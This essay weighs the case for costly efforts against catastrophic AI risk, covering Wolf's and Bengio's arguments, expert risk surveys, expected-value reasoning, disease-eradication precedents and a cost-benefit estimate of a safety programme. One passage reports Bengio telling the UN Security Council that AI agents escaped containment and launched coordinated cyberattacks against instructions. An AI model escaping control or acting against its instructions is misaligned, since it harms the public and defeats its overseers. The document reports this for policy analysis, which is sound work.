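# The moral case for a large effort against catastrophic AI risk when the effort may fail

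## The argument and what it asks of society

Many scientists, politicians and commentators fear that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Some argue that society must make a serious attempt to prevent one even if the attempt will probably fail. Martin Wolf, chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, took that position in a June 2026 column that The Irish Times printed as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*. He concluded that AI is "definitely dangerous", that "we should certainly try to regulate it", and that "in all probability, the attempt will fail".

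Wolf is certain that society should try to prevent an AI catastrophe but doubts that it will succeed. These views are consistent, because an attempt that will probably fail still has some chance of success. Whether that chance justifies the money, law and political effort depends on what is at stake and how much the attempt requires.

Wolf leaves this step to the reader and spends most of the column on the dangers and the obstacles. The dangers include a loss of accountability once machines make decisions for companies and armies, attacks on essential computer systems, and the design of lethal pathogens. On the obstacles, he cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who sees two arms races, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China. Ferguson thinks the American government leaves its companies alone largely because of the race with China, so an agreement between the two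 countries would have to come first. Wolf therefore proposes an AI disarmament treaty between them, although their rivalry makes this the hardest step to take.

He gave the details of the programme later that month in the Financial Times column *We have to manage the AI revolution*. He proposed that AI systems be tested before release, as medicines are, that the people behind harmful systems face criminal and civil penalties, and that a global agreement cover both. "Uncertainty justifies readiness, not complacency," he wrote. An Irish Times article that September, *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026), went further and supported slowing innovation itself, calling this the right decision even though it would be hard, "both practically and politically".

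### The premises

Some of Wolf's worries lie outside the argument about catastrophe. Lost jobs and faked videos are serious harms, but a society can usually respond to them after they arrive. *Catastrophic risk* here means the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control of the future. *Extinction risk*, the chance that every human dies, is the worst part of catastrophic risk. Many fears about catastrophe concern *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task.

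With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI catastrophe would be extreme and irreversible.
2. It is likely enough to matter.
3. Some available effort would make it less likely.
4. Society can bear the cost of that effort.
5. Therefore society must make the effort, even if the effort will probably fail.

The argument calls for early action because the harm may be irreversible. Governments often regulate after the damage is done. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of birth defects around 1960, they required stricter drug testing, which made later patients safer. Nobody could tighten the rules after extinction, and people who had permanently lost control of their future could not vote to take it back. If the harm from AI is of that kind, society has to act while the danger is still uncertain. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left the AI company Anthropic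 in 2026, thinks it is. "Humanity may not survive this transition," Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Benton's experience in AI safety gives the warning some weight, but Benton does not say how probable this outcome is.

"Likely enough to matter" is vague because no single threshold fits every case. A one-in-a-thousand risk justifies a cheap and effective precaution but might not justify an expensive one that hardly works.

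The step about cost also has a gap, because a rich country can afford many things that are not worth doing. The conclusion follows only if the effort is worth its cost as well as affordable, and judging that requires a way to compare a certain expense with an uncertain benefit.

### Expected value and partial success

The usual method is to calculate *expected value* by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of a flooded basement next winter, and a flood would do $20,000 of damage. The expected loss is $2,000. A $300 pump that can handle only one flood in four would reduce the chance of damage to 7.5% and the expected loss to $1,500. The pump saves $500 on average, which is more than its price, so the owner should buy it.

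This pump would probably fail in a flood, and it is even more likely that no flood will come and the pump will go unused. It is still a sensible purchase at $300. It would be a bad purchase at $600, or at $300 in a house where floods were ten times rarer. Someone who accepts the method can therefore reject a particular pump, or a particular AI policy, without being inconsistent.

The example also distinguishes the chance of a catastrophe from the *chance of success*, which is the probability that an effort prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. People often confuse the two when they talk about AI. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if society does nothing, and an effort has a one-in-five chance of averting it. Out of a hundred possible futures, ninety are safe anyway, eight end in catastrophe despite the effort, and the effort saves two. The risk falls from 10%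 to 8%, or by two *percentage points*, the unit for a change in a probability.

The estimated probability of catastrophe alone is therefore a poor guide to how much reason there is to act. Someone who puts the risk at 50% but thinks an effort would reduce it by only a hundredth expects the effort to remove half a percentage point of risk. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and thinks the same effort would halve it expects it to remove a full percentage point, and so has twice as much reason to support the effort.

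Success can also be partial. An effort might delay a dangerous system by some years and give researchers time to make it safer. It might turn an event that would have killed everyone into one that kills many. When Wolf predicts failure, he could mean that the United States and China will sign nothing, that they will sign and then cheat, or that a treaty will hold but fail to cover the danger that matters. These failures would have different effects. A treaty that collapses after five years may have delayed the danger for that long. Talks that never produce a text may still leave the two governments with a shared list of incidents and a hotline. An all-or-nothing estimate of the odds leaves out these gains, as well as any harm a failed attempt does.

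### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who say that society must try even if it will probably fail can mean claims of quite different strength.

In the mildest version of the argument, which is based on cost-benefit analysis, society must try if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. A low chance of success is no objection, because the expected benefit already accounts for it. Few people would dispute this principle, but it settles little without estimates of the benefit and the cost. For example, an official who thinks that the risk is tiny and that a treaty would be ruinous can accept the principle and still do nothing.

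According to the long-odds version, society must try even when the chance of success is low. If the stakes are so large that the expected benefits still exceed the costs, this is the cost-benefit version with bigger numbers. It becomes a separate claim when the calculation is inconclusive, either because nobody can estimate the odds or because the result depends entirely on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. A defender then has to show that such a calculation is reliable, or that people can have a duty to try that does not depend on the expected benefit.

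The unconditional version of the argument is that society must try whatever the odds. Although this version is the easiest to turn into a slogan, it is the hardest to defend. Taken literally, it applies even to an effort with no chance of success, so it drops the premise that some available effort would help. It also gives legislators no way to choose between a promising bill and a hopeless one, since both satisfy it.

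Wolf's position fits the cost-benefit version and the long-odds version equally well. He is certain that society should try and expects the effort to fail, but he doesn't state the odds of success or how much society should give up for the attempt.

### Bengio's version

The fullest case of this kind from a leading AI researcher is by Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he wrote that companies were racing to build machines smarter than people, and that nobody knew how to make such machines behave as their developers intended. He therefore called for a "massive collective effort" to find out how.

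That phrase was about research, but Bengio also raised a political problem. He reasoned that the world could manage without a scientific solution if every country and company could agree to run no experiment with a real risk of creating an uncontrollable AI. Nobody expects agreement that complete, so he wanted work on both problems. He also argued that, with stakes this high, anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence, and he had not seen any.

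Bengio then addressed the objection that the technology has already spread and regulation will fail. He granted that the first part might be true but replied that "even just reducing the probability of catastrophes would be a win". He expected no single measure to be enough, so he proposed layering several so that if one failed, another might still work.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats incomplete success as failure. It is less helpful in deciding whether the effort is worthwhile, because a small reduction in risk is a win only if society hasn't given up something worth more to get it. Bengio accepts this elsewhere in the essay, where he asks for the benefits and harms of every choice to be weighed, which places him closest to the cost-benefit version. He also denies relying on a tiny probability, and cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level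 harm at 5%.

Bengio's earlier warnings had described possibilities, but on 23 September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks, contrary to instructions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He asked for licences like those governments require in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, for compulsory liability insurance, and for a rule that developers show independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it. A week earlier he had told the news agency AFP that the world needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026).

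Bengio is alarmed too, but he is more hopeful than Wolf. He told the Security Council he was confident that people can build AI that stays under their control. In January, Fortune (2026) reported the technical idea behind this confidence. Engineers would start with a core model that has no goals of its own and only makes honest predictions about the world, and they could then build more capable systems on it and check them. If Bengio is right, the effort is much more likely to succeed than Wolf thinks, and the cost-benefit argument is enough to justify trying. If the idea doesn't work or comes too late, the case depends more on law and treaties, about which Wolf is pessimistic.

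### Who owes the effort, and how large it is

The argument applies first to governments, because they can bind companies, raise taxes and sign treaties. In March, The Elders (2026), a group of former national leaders, declared with AI researchers and Nobel laureates that a government's "first responsibility is to protect its citizens." Bengio also put the responsibility on policymakers earlier that year, at the launch of an international scientific report on AI safety, according to the headline of Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

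Companies owe something too, since they are creating the danger. They say they would slow down if their rivals did. Bengio told the Security Council that they can slow down now and that the race is a product of their own choices, but that "we shouldn't count on it". Benton explains that falling behind is so damaging that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Companies may well have a duty they are unlikely to fulfil, which is an argument for giving governments the power to enforce it.

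Citizens can do little individually. Wolf argues that they should still be heard because democracy is "a shared political project", and he rejects the idea that only experts may comment. Voters share a joint duty, which they can help meet by backing candidates who will act, and funders have a larger share of it. People inside the industry have a more specific role. In an open letter to them published in October, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had long played down the danger because he loved the work.

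A *large effort* means action on the scale of a national programme: major research funding, binding law, a treaty, or an enforced slowdown. A *pause* is an agreed or enforced halt or slowdown in building more capable AI. In *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, Scott (2026) calls for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build safe AI, has CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), which is a large sum for one laboratory but well short of the Manhattan Project's scale.

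Proposals to reduce AI risk often combine small demands with large ones. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported on an open letter whose signatories want both an international regulator and public disclosure of AI security breaches by companies. A disclosure rule is a small burden that one country can adopt alone, while an international regulator requires many governments to give up some freedom of action. A legislator could reasonably vote for the rule and doubt the regulator, so the argument has to succeed separately for each proposal.

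Critics raise three main objections. The first is that slowing AI would also delay the medicines and economic growth it may bring, and people alive today would bear much of that loss. The second is that rival companies and countries will not hold back together. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa took this view when he told Scientific American, "Zero chance there will be a slowdown". Third, critics doubt that lawmakers can pass and enforce effective rules before the systems they mean to control arrive.

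## Estimating the danger and the chance that an effort would help

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the danger by counting past cases. The published figures are judgements, and they vary with who made them, what event they had in mind and what period they considered. Anyone using a figure needs to know all three.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

The best-known figure is the 5% that Bengio cited, which comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the October 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. Each received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for two of the questions and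 10% for the third.

Forecasting specialists had been less alarmed. A tournament in 2022 brought experts on AI and other global risks together with *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports a gap for extinction from any cause, with medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Experts may rate a danger higher because they know more about it, or because people who worry about a danger are more likely to study it.

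The newest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In an earlier round, *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered, including computer scientists, economists and think-tank staff. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

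People who work on AI safety give higher figures. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports a February 2026 poll of 59 people attending a summit on threats to humanity's survival.

| Who answered, and when | Event | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
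| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | No limit | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | Within 100 years | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, because humans cannot control AI | No limit | 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% |
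| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI-related death of over a tenth of humanity, if progress is slow | By 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI-related death of over a tenth of humanity, if progress is rapid | By 2100 | 10% |

These rows estimate the chances of different outcomes. If AI took permanent control of the world and killed few people, the safety leaders would count it as a catastrophe and the institute would not. One safety leader put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

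How to combine the institute's two figures depends on how likely each kind of progress is. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the panel gave a weight of 23% to the rapid scenario, 28% to the slow one, and the rest to a scenario in between. (The institute later corrected its description of these weights, because it had asked panellists to predict how their colleagues would eventually classify events.) If the weights are roughly right, and the middle scenario's risk lies between the other two, the overall risk by 2100 is between 4% and 8%. This range is rough, because medians can't be combined exactly, and it may be too low. The same panel also forecast whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence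 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). This should move some weight from the slow scenario to the rapid one, though a single result does not settle how fast AI will advance.

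### Why the answers differ

Some of the spread comes from who was surveyed. The safety leaders attended an event for people who already regard the risk as serious, and the organisers acknowledge that this probably raised the average. An audience at Harvard gave an even higher estimate before a public event on the subject. Its median answer to nearly the same question that the researchers received in 2023 was about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Neither figure is a good guide to what AI researchers in general think.

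The wording of the questions also matters. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high as those asked the broader question. Grace and colleagues had assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questionnaire and declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

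In *FAQ*, Grace answers a related suspicion, that worried researchers volunteered and pushed the figure up. The invitation did not mention risk, 15% of those invited took part, and respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence against the suspicion. The last result also suggests that the 5% is less informative than it seems, as some of those respondents may have used it to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

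Researchers seem less alarmed when asked what worries them most. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, put that question to 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The answers are also more than two years old, and opinion may have changed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which over half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

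Experts who examine the evidence together still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 study in which a group of sceptics and a group of people concerned about AI studied and debated the question for weeks. The groups began about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended about as far apart. They also searched for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would close the gap by only about one percentage point. When asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, however, the sceptics gave a median estimate of 30% and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how complete it would be.

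A slow danger gives people time to respond. In the magazine Noema in 2023, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues called extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely". They argued that AI needs people to mine metals, build chip factories and run power stations, that it could do without them only in a fully automated economy, and that people could intervene at each step towards such an economy. Bengio expects people to have much less time. He reasons that an AI as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, improve its successors within months, and speed up robotics.

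The institute's 2026 panel disagreed on a similar point. Some members expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Most of the panel therefore expects some kind of warning, but governments would still have to act on it quickly.

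Knowledge of AI safety may also affect how concerned experts are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which many AI experts had little exposure to the field's basic concepts, and those who were least concerned were also the least familiar with them. Ignorance could be making them complacent, but it is just as possible that people who see no danger don't bother to read about it.

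Individual insiders sometimes give estimates well above the medians. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade above 10%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which quotes the BBC. The expert panel gave only 5% by 2050 for a much less deadly event, even assuming rapid progress. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and working close to the most advanced systems doesn't make him a tested forecaster of extinction. He considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), so his concern is with their successors. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher,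 saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term". Readers could take "meaningful" to mean 1% or 30%, which is one reason surveyors ask for numbers.

### Whether policy can use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think estimates of the probability of extinction by AI do more harm than good. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) describes three ways to estimate a probability: from past records, as insurers do for car crashes; from well-tested physics, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts; and from judgement, when there is neither a record nor a theory. They argue that only judgement is available for extinction by AI.

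A good record on other questions doesn't solve this. Superforecasters earned their reputation on elections, prices and wars, where hundreds of outcomes show whether events they rated at 20% happened a fifth of the time. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction that way. Rare events are especially hard to check, because over any realistic number of trials, someone who says 1% when the true chance is 0.01% will look almost as accurate as someone who says 0.01%. The AI experts also have no record of predicting the arrival or effects of AI as capable as people. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that an expert's hunch is not such a reason, even when stated as a percentage.

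Asking more respondents does not remove the difficulty. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI language models answered the 2023 question. The models agreed with one another far more closely than the human researchers had. But they learned from much of the same human writing, so their agreement adds very little evidence.

The best reply accepts most of this but denies that policy needs an accurate number. Grace points out that a decision to leave AI alone also depends on a guess about the danger, usually an unstated one. Bengio wants extinction risks to get special attention "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". On this view, a legislator only has to judge whether the risk is high enough to make a particular effort worthwhile, not whether it is 2% or 25%. For a cheap and useful effort, that threshold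 may be low, perhaps 1 in 1,000.

Most of the evidence passes a test of that kind. Even the superforecasters, the least worried group in the table, gave an estimate of 0.38%, nearly four times 1 in 1,000. But some individuals were far less worried. According to a reader's comment beneath the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the lowest 5% of forecasts in the 2022 tournament were below one in a million. A legislator who shares that view can reject the case for action without contradiction, and surveys can't prove the view wrong.

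The reply is weaker for expensive efforts. If a measure costs a hundred times as much and works equally well, the risk needed to justify it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, which is in the middle of the disputed range. So even after a large discount for unreliability, the surveys are good enough to support research, inspections and other moderate measures, but they are a poor basis for a costly worldwide pause unless other arguments support it. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position, since they favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

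### Estimating the chance that an effort would help

Far fewer people have tried to estimate the chance of success. It is easier to judge in steps. Take a treaty that requires a licence before anyone trains a very powerful AI. To prevent a catastrophe, it has to clear four hurdles: governments must adopt it, it must come into force before the dangerous system exists, companies and countries must obey it, and the licensing must actually stop the danger. The chance of success is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

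P(success) = P(adopted) × P(in time, if adopted) × P(obeyed, if in time) × P(effective, if obeyed)

Suppose someone puts these at 30%, 50%, 60% and 40%. The product is 3.6%. If the danger without the treaty is 10%, the treaty would lower it by 3.6% of that, or 0.36 percentage points. Each figure looks fairly hopeful on its own, but together they imply that the treaty would almost certainly fail to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen.

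Supporters of a policy tend to leave out a step. A campaigner who has worked for years to pass a law may treat its passage as success and forget that the regulator has no inspectors. In the example, leaving out the timing step would double the estimate to 7.2%.

Pessimists often make the opposite error of treating the steps as unrelated. Asked about each step separately, they might give a 30% chance that a treaty is adopted, 25% that it comes in time, 30% that it is obeyed and 20% that it works, and multiply these to get 0.45%, an eighth of the earlier result. Each of the last three figures may be reasonable as an average over all futures, including those in which governments never took the danger seriously, but the calculation should use the odds in the futures where they signed. Whatever persuaded the United States and China to adopt a treaty, such as a frightening accident, would probably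 also persuade them to hurry and to enforce it.

The statistician Nate Silver made this mistake in *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (2015). He divided Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. But a candidate who survives the early stages has shown lasting support, so his chance at the later ones should go up. Trump won the nomination the next year, though that alone does not refute the estimate, since a 2% event can happen.

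Sometimes success at one step makes the next step harder. If a bill passes only because its sponsors removed the strict parts, it is less likely to be effective than it seemed at the start. An effort can also succeed in more than one way. A failed treaty might leave behind the draft of a national law, and the estimate of the effort's total chance of success has to include the chance that this law helps.

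There is some evidence about individual steps, such as whether and when governments will act. In the 2026 forecasts, experts and superforecasters both gave a median 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. These six years matter because a restriction in 2034 may be too late for a system built in 2031. Blocking a single release is also a much smaller step than agreeing to a treaty.

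The most relevant study of whether an effort would help is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It used the Delphi method, surveying 272 experts in several rounds so that they could reconsider after seeing how the group answered. In late 2025, the experts judged 24 types of risk from AI over the following five years. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if things carried on as usual, but only five if society took practical measures to reduce the risks.

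These experts evidently think that ordinary precautions work. But they assumed that society had already taken the precautions, so their answers don't cover whether society would adopt them, do so in time and obey them. Counting the risks above 10% also doesn't show how much each risk fell, because a fall from 11% to 9% counts as much as a fall from 40% to 5%. And the threshold for catastrophe was comparatively low, at around a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so measures that prevent disasters of that size might do little against a superintelligence.

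### Two campaigns against disease

Because the estimates for AI are so uncertain, it helps to check how accurate official expectations were for earlier efforts that looked very difficult. The World Health Organization (WHO) tried to eradicate two diseases in the decades after the Second World War. Its leaders were hopeful about malaria and doubtful about smallpox.

WHO's member states adopted smallpox eradication as a goal in 1959, on a Soviet proposal, but provided little money. By the mid-1960s the disease still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. In 1966 the members considered a stronger programme, with $2.4 million a year from WHO's budget. Donald Henderson, the American doctor who went on to run it, recalled in *Smallpox: The Death of a Disease* (2009) that the proposal passed by two votes. He also wrote that WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, thought eradication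 impossible and wanted an American in charge so that the United States would take the blame. Henderson was describing a former superior many years later, so his account of Candau's motive may be unreliable.

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO's members declared the disease eradicated in 1980. In the official history, *Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988), Frank Fenner and colleagues put the cost since 1967 at about $300 million, two-thirds of which came from the affected countries. They estimated the savings at more than $1 billion a year, mostly because countries could stop vaccinating. The campaign also left trained staff and methods of tracking outbreaks, which helped WHO start a worldwide programme of childhood immunisation in 1974.

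Henderson reports that Candau thought eradication would require vaccinating practically everyone on earth, including people in the remotest villages. That would have been close to impossible, but health workers found that they could instead look for outbreaks and vaccinate the people around each one. Candau's pessimistic estimate had assumed near-universal vaccination, which the campaign turned out not to need.

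The programme was worth supporting whether or not Candau was right about the odds. Even at a 10% chance of success, the expected saving of $100 million a year would have repaid the $300 million cost in three years, without counting the lives saved.

The malaria campaign began with confidence. Trials of the insecticide DDT had gone extremely well, and Paul Russell, a leading American malaria specialist, wrote in *Man's Mastery of Malaria* (1955) that any nation could now afford to banish the disease. WHO's members adopted eradication as a goal that year at Candau's urging. Teams would spray the inside walls of houses for several years, until the parasite died out among the residents. They had to hurry, because some mosquitoes were already becoming resistant to DDT.

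The campaign cost well over $1 billion, several times as much as eradicating smallpox. It never covered most of sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria was worst, and in 1969 WHO's members gave up the plan to eradicate the disease worldwide within a set time. José Nájera and colleagues, in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme* (2011), blame a rigid plan that managers applied everywhere and a neglect of research, which seemed unnecessary when eradication seemed close.

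The campaign failed but still did a lot of good. Of 143 countries that had malaria in 1950, 37 were free of it by 1978, although most of these were in Europe and the Americas and some would have eliminated it anyway. Elsewhere the gains did not last. Sri Lanka had fewer than 20 recorded cases in 1963 and more than half a million in 1969, after it cut back spraying. The campaign also left behind insecticide-resistant mosquitoes and a shortage of malaria researchers, which made later work harder.

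The two campaigns show that experienced officials can be far too optimistic or far too pessimistic about a large effort, and that an effort can miss its goal and still save many lives. They don't show how often efforts that seem unlikely to work succeed, because people remember successes like smallpox more than failures. Smallpox is still the only human disease that people have eradicated. International campaigns tried and failed to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever and yaws, a disfiguring skin disease, and hardly anyone outside public health has heard of them.

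The comparison with AI is loose in other ways too. The smallpox virus did not become more capable from year to year, and no company or country stood to profit from spreading it. The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate against it without giving up any advantage over each other. The Baruch Plan of 1946, a failed American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which succeeded in cutting the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, are closer precedents for rivals who would have to give something up. WHO could also learn from its mistakes and try again after its first smallpox programme achieved little in seven years. Governments could likewise try again after an AI treaty failed, provided that the catastrophe had not already happened.

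## Calculating how much a society should spend

Smallpox eradication paid for itself through the money countries saved on vaccination, but an effort against AI catastrophe would probably produce few such savings. Its main benefit would be to make people less likely to die, and comparing that with the cost requires putting a price on a small reduction in the risk of death.

Governments already use such a price, the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. Economists estimate the figure by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for dangerous work. American agencies use a value of about $10 million when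 they decide whether a road improvement or a pollution limit is worth its cost.

This is a fairly modest basis for public spending. A government that relies on it spends roughly what its citizens would pay for their own protection, and it doesn't have to decide how much future generations matter.

### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to measures that the United States could fund for ten years. These include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms-control work, and research on AI safety and governance. They put the total cost at less than $400 billion. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, which leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die.

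They assume that the measures would lower the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in the catastrophe would be at least five in nine. The measures would therefore lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that is an expected 181,500 lives saved. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.

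Government analysts also *discount* future benefits, which means they count a benefit as worth less the later it arrives. Shulman and Thornley use a rate of 7% a year, the highest that American regulators apply, and assume that the country pays the whole bill at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. Dividing $1.27 trillion by 1.07 ten times leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

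They chose cautious figures at each step. With the assumptions they find more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point fall in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. Even on the cautious figures, the benefit exceeds the cost if the government counts only the years of life saved for Americans alive today, which are worth $517 billion.

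The programme does not pass every test that health officials use. American researchers often cite a limit of $50,000 for a medical treatment that adds one year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley value the programme at $412 billion if each such year is worth $100,000, so at $50,000 it would be worth about $206 billion, roughly half its cost. They reply that the lower limit has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the 1990s. The reply is reasonable, but the programme passes comfortably only if the government values lives as its transport and environmental agencies do.

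### The 1-in-1,000 test

The weakest input is the fall of 0.1 percentage points, because Shulman and Thornley have no data from which to derive it. Instead, they ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours in 2025, which differ only in the things we are unsure about. If the evidence makes something 55% likely, it happens in 55% of the worlds. They think the measures would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least 1 of every 1,000 worlds, a threshold they call "a low bar".

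The test combines the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of success into the single number that a cost-benefit analysis needs. But few people have practice in telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, so a confident feeling that the reduction is large enough is weak evidence. Comparing the reduction with the total risk is easier. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, Shulman and Thornley put the combined chance of nuclear, biological and AI catastrophe at 1.85% per decade. The measures would have to remove about a nineteenth of that risk to pass the test. Someone who thinks the total risk is below 1 in 1,000 has to conclude that they fail it.

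The programme could fall somewhat short of the test and still be worth buying. It costs $400 billion, and a reduction of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion, so it breaks even at about 0.06 points, or 1 world in 1,600. (Shulman and Thornley do not give this figure or the other break-even points below, which follow from their numbers.)

Little of the programme's cost is for AI. Measures against pandemics take about $300 billion, while AI safety and governance "might cost up to $10 billion". A legislator could therefore accept the whole calculation because of the vaccines and learn almost nothing about AI. The AI spending alone breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, which is a 1 in 65,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. Ord's estimate for AI works out at about 1% per decade, so the research would need to remove roughly 1/700 of that risk, or 1/70 if the risk were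 ten times smaller. It is hard to be confident that a decade of well-run research couldn't do that much.

The method can also justify larger efforts with poor odds. The licensing treaty in the earlier example, with its 3.6% chance of success, lowered the risk by 0.36 percentage points. If the danger came within the decade and was as deadly as Shulman and Thornley assume, that reduction would be worth about $2.3 trillion to the United States on their cautious figures. But any benefits of AI that the treaty delayed would have to be subtracted, and these may be much larger than the cost of running it.

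Private funders may want a stricter test. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000. A donor who wants to save as many people as possible, wherever they live, should compare AI safety with those charities rather than with American road rules. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people, so $10 billion of AI research would match the charities if it had about a 1 in 2,500 chance of averting one. That chance is 26 times higher than the government's test requires, although a donor who also counts future generations would accept a lower one.

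### Jones's model of the best total

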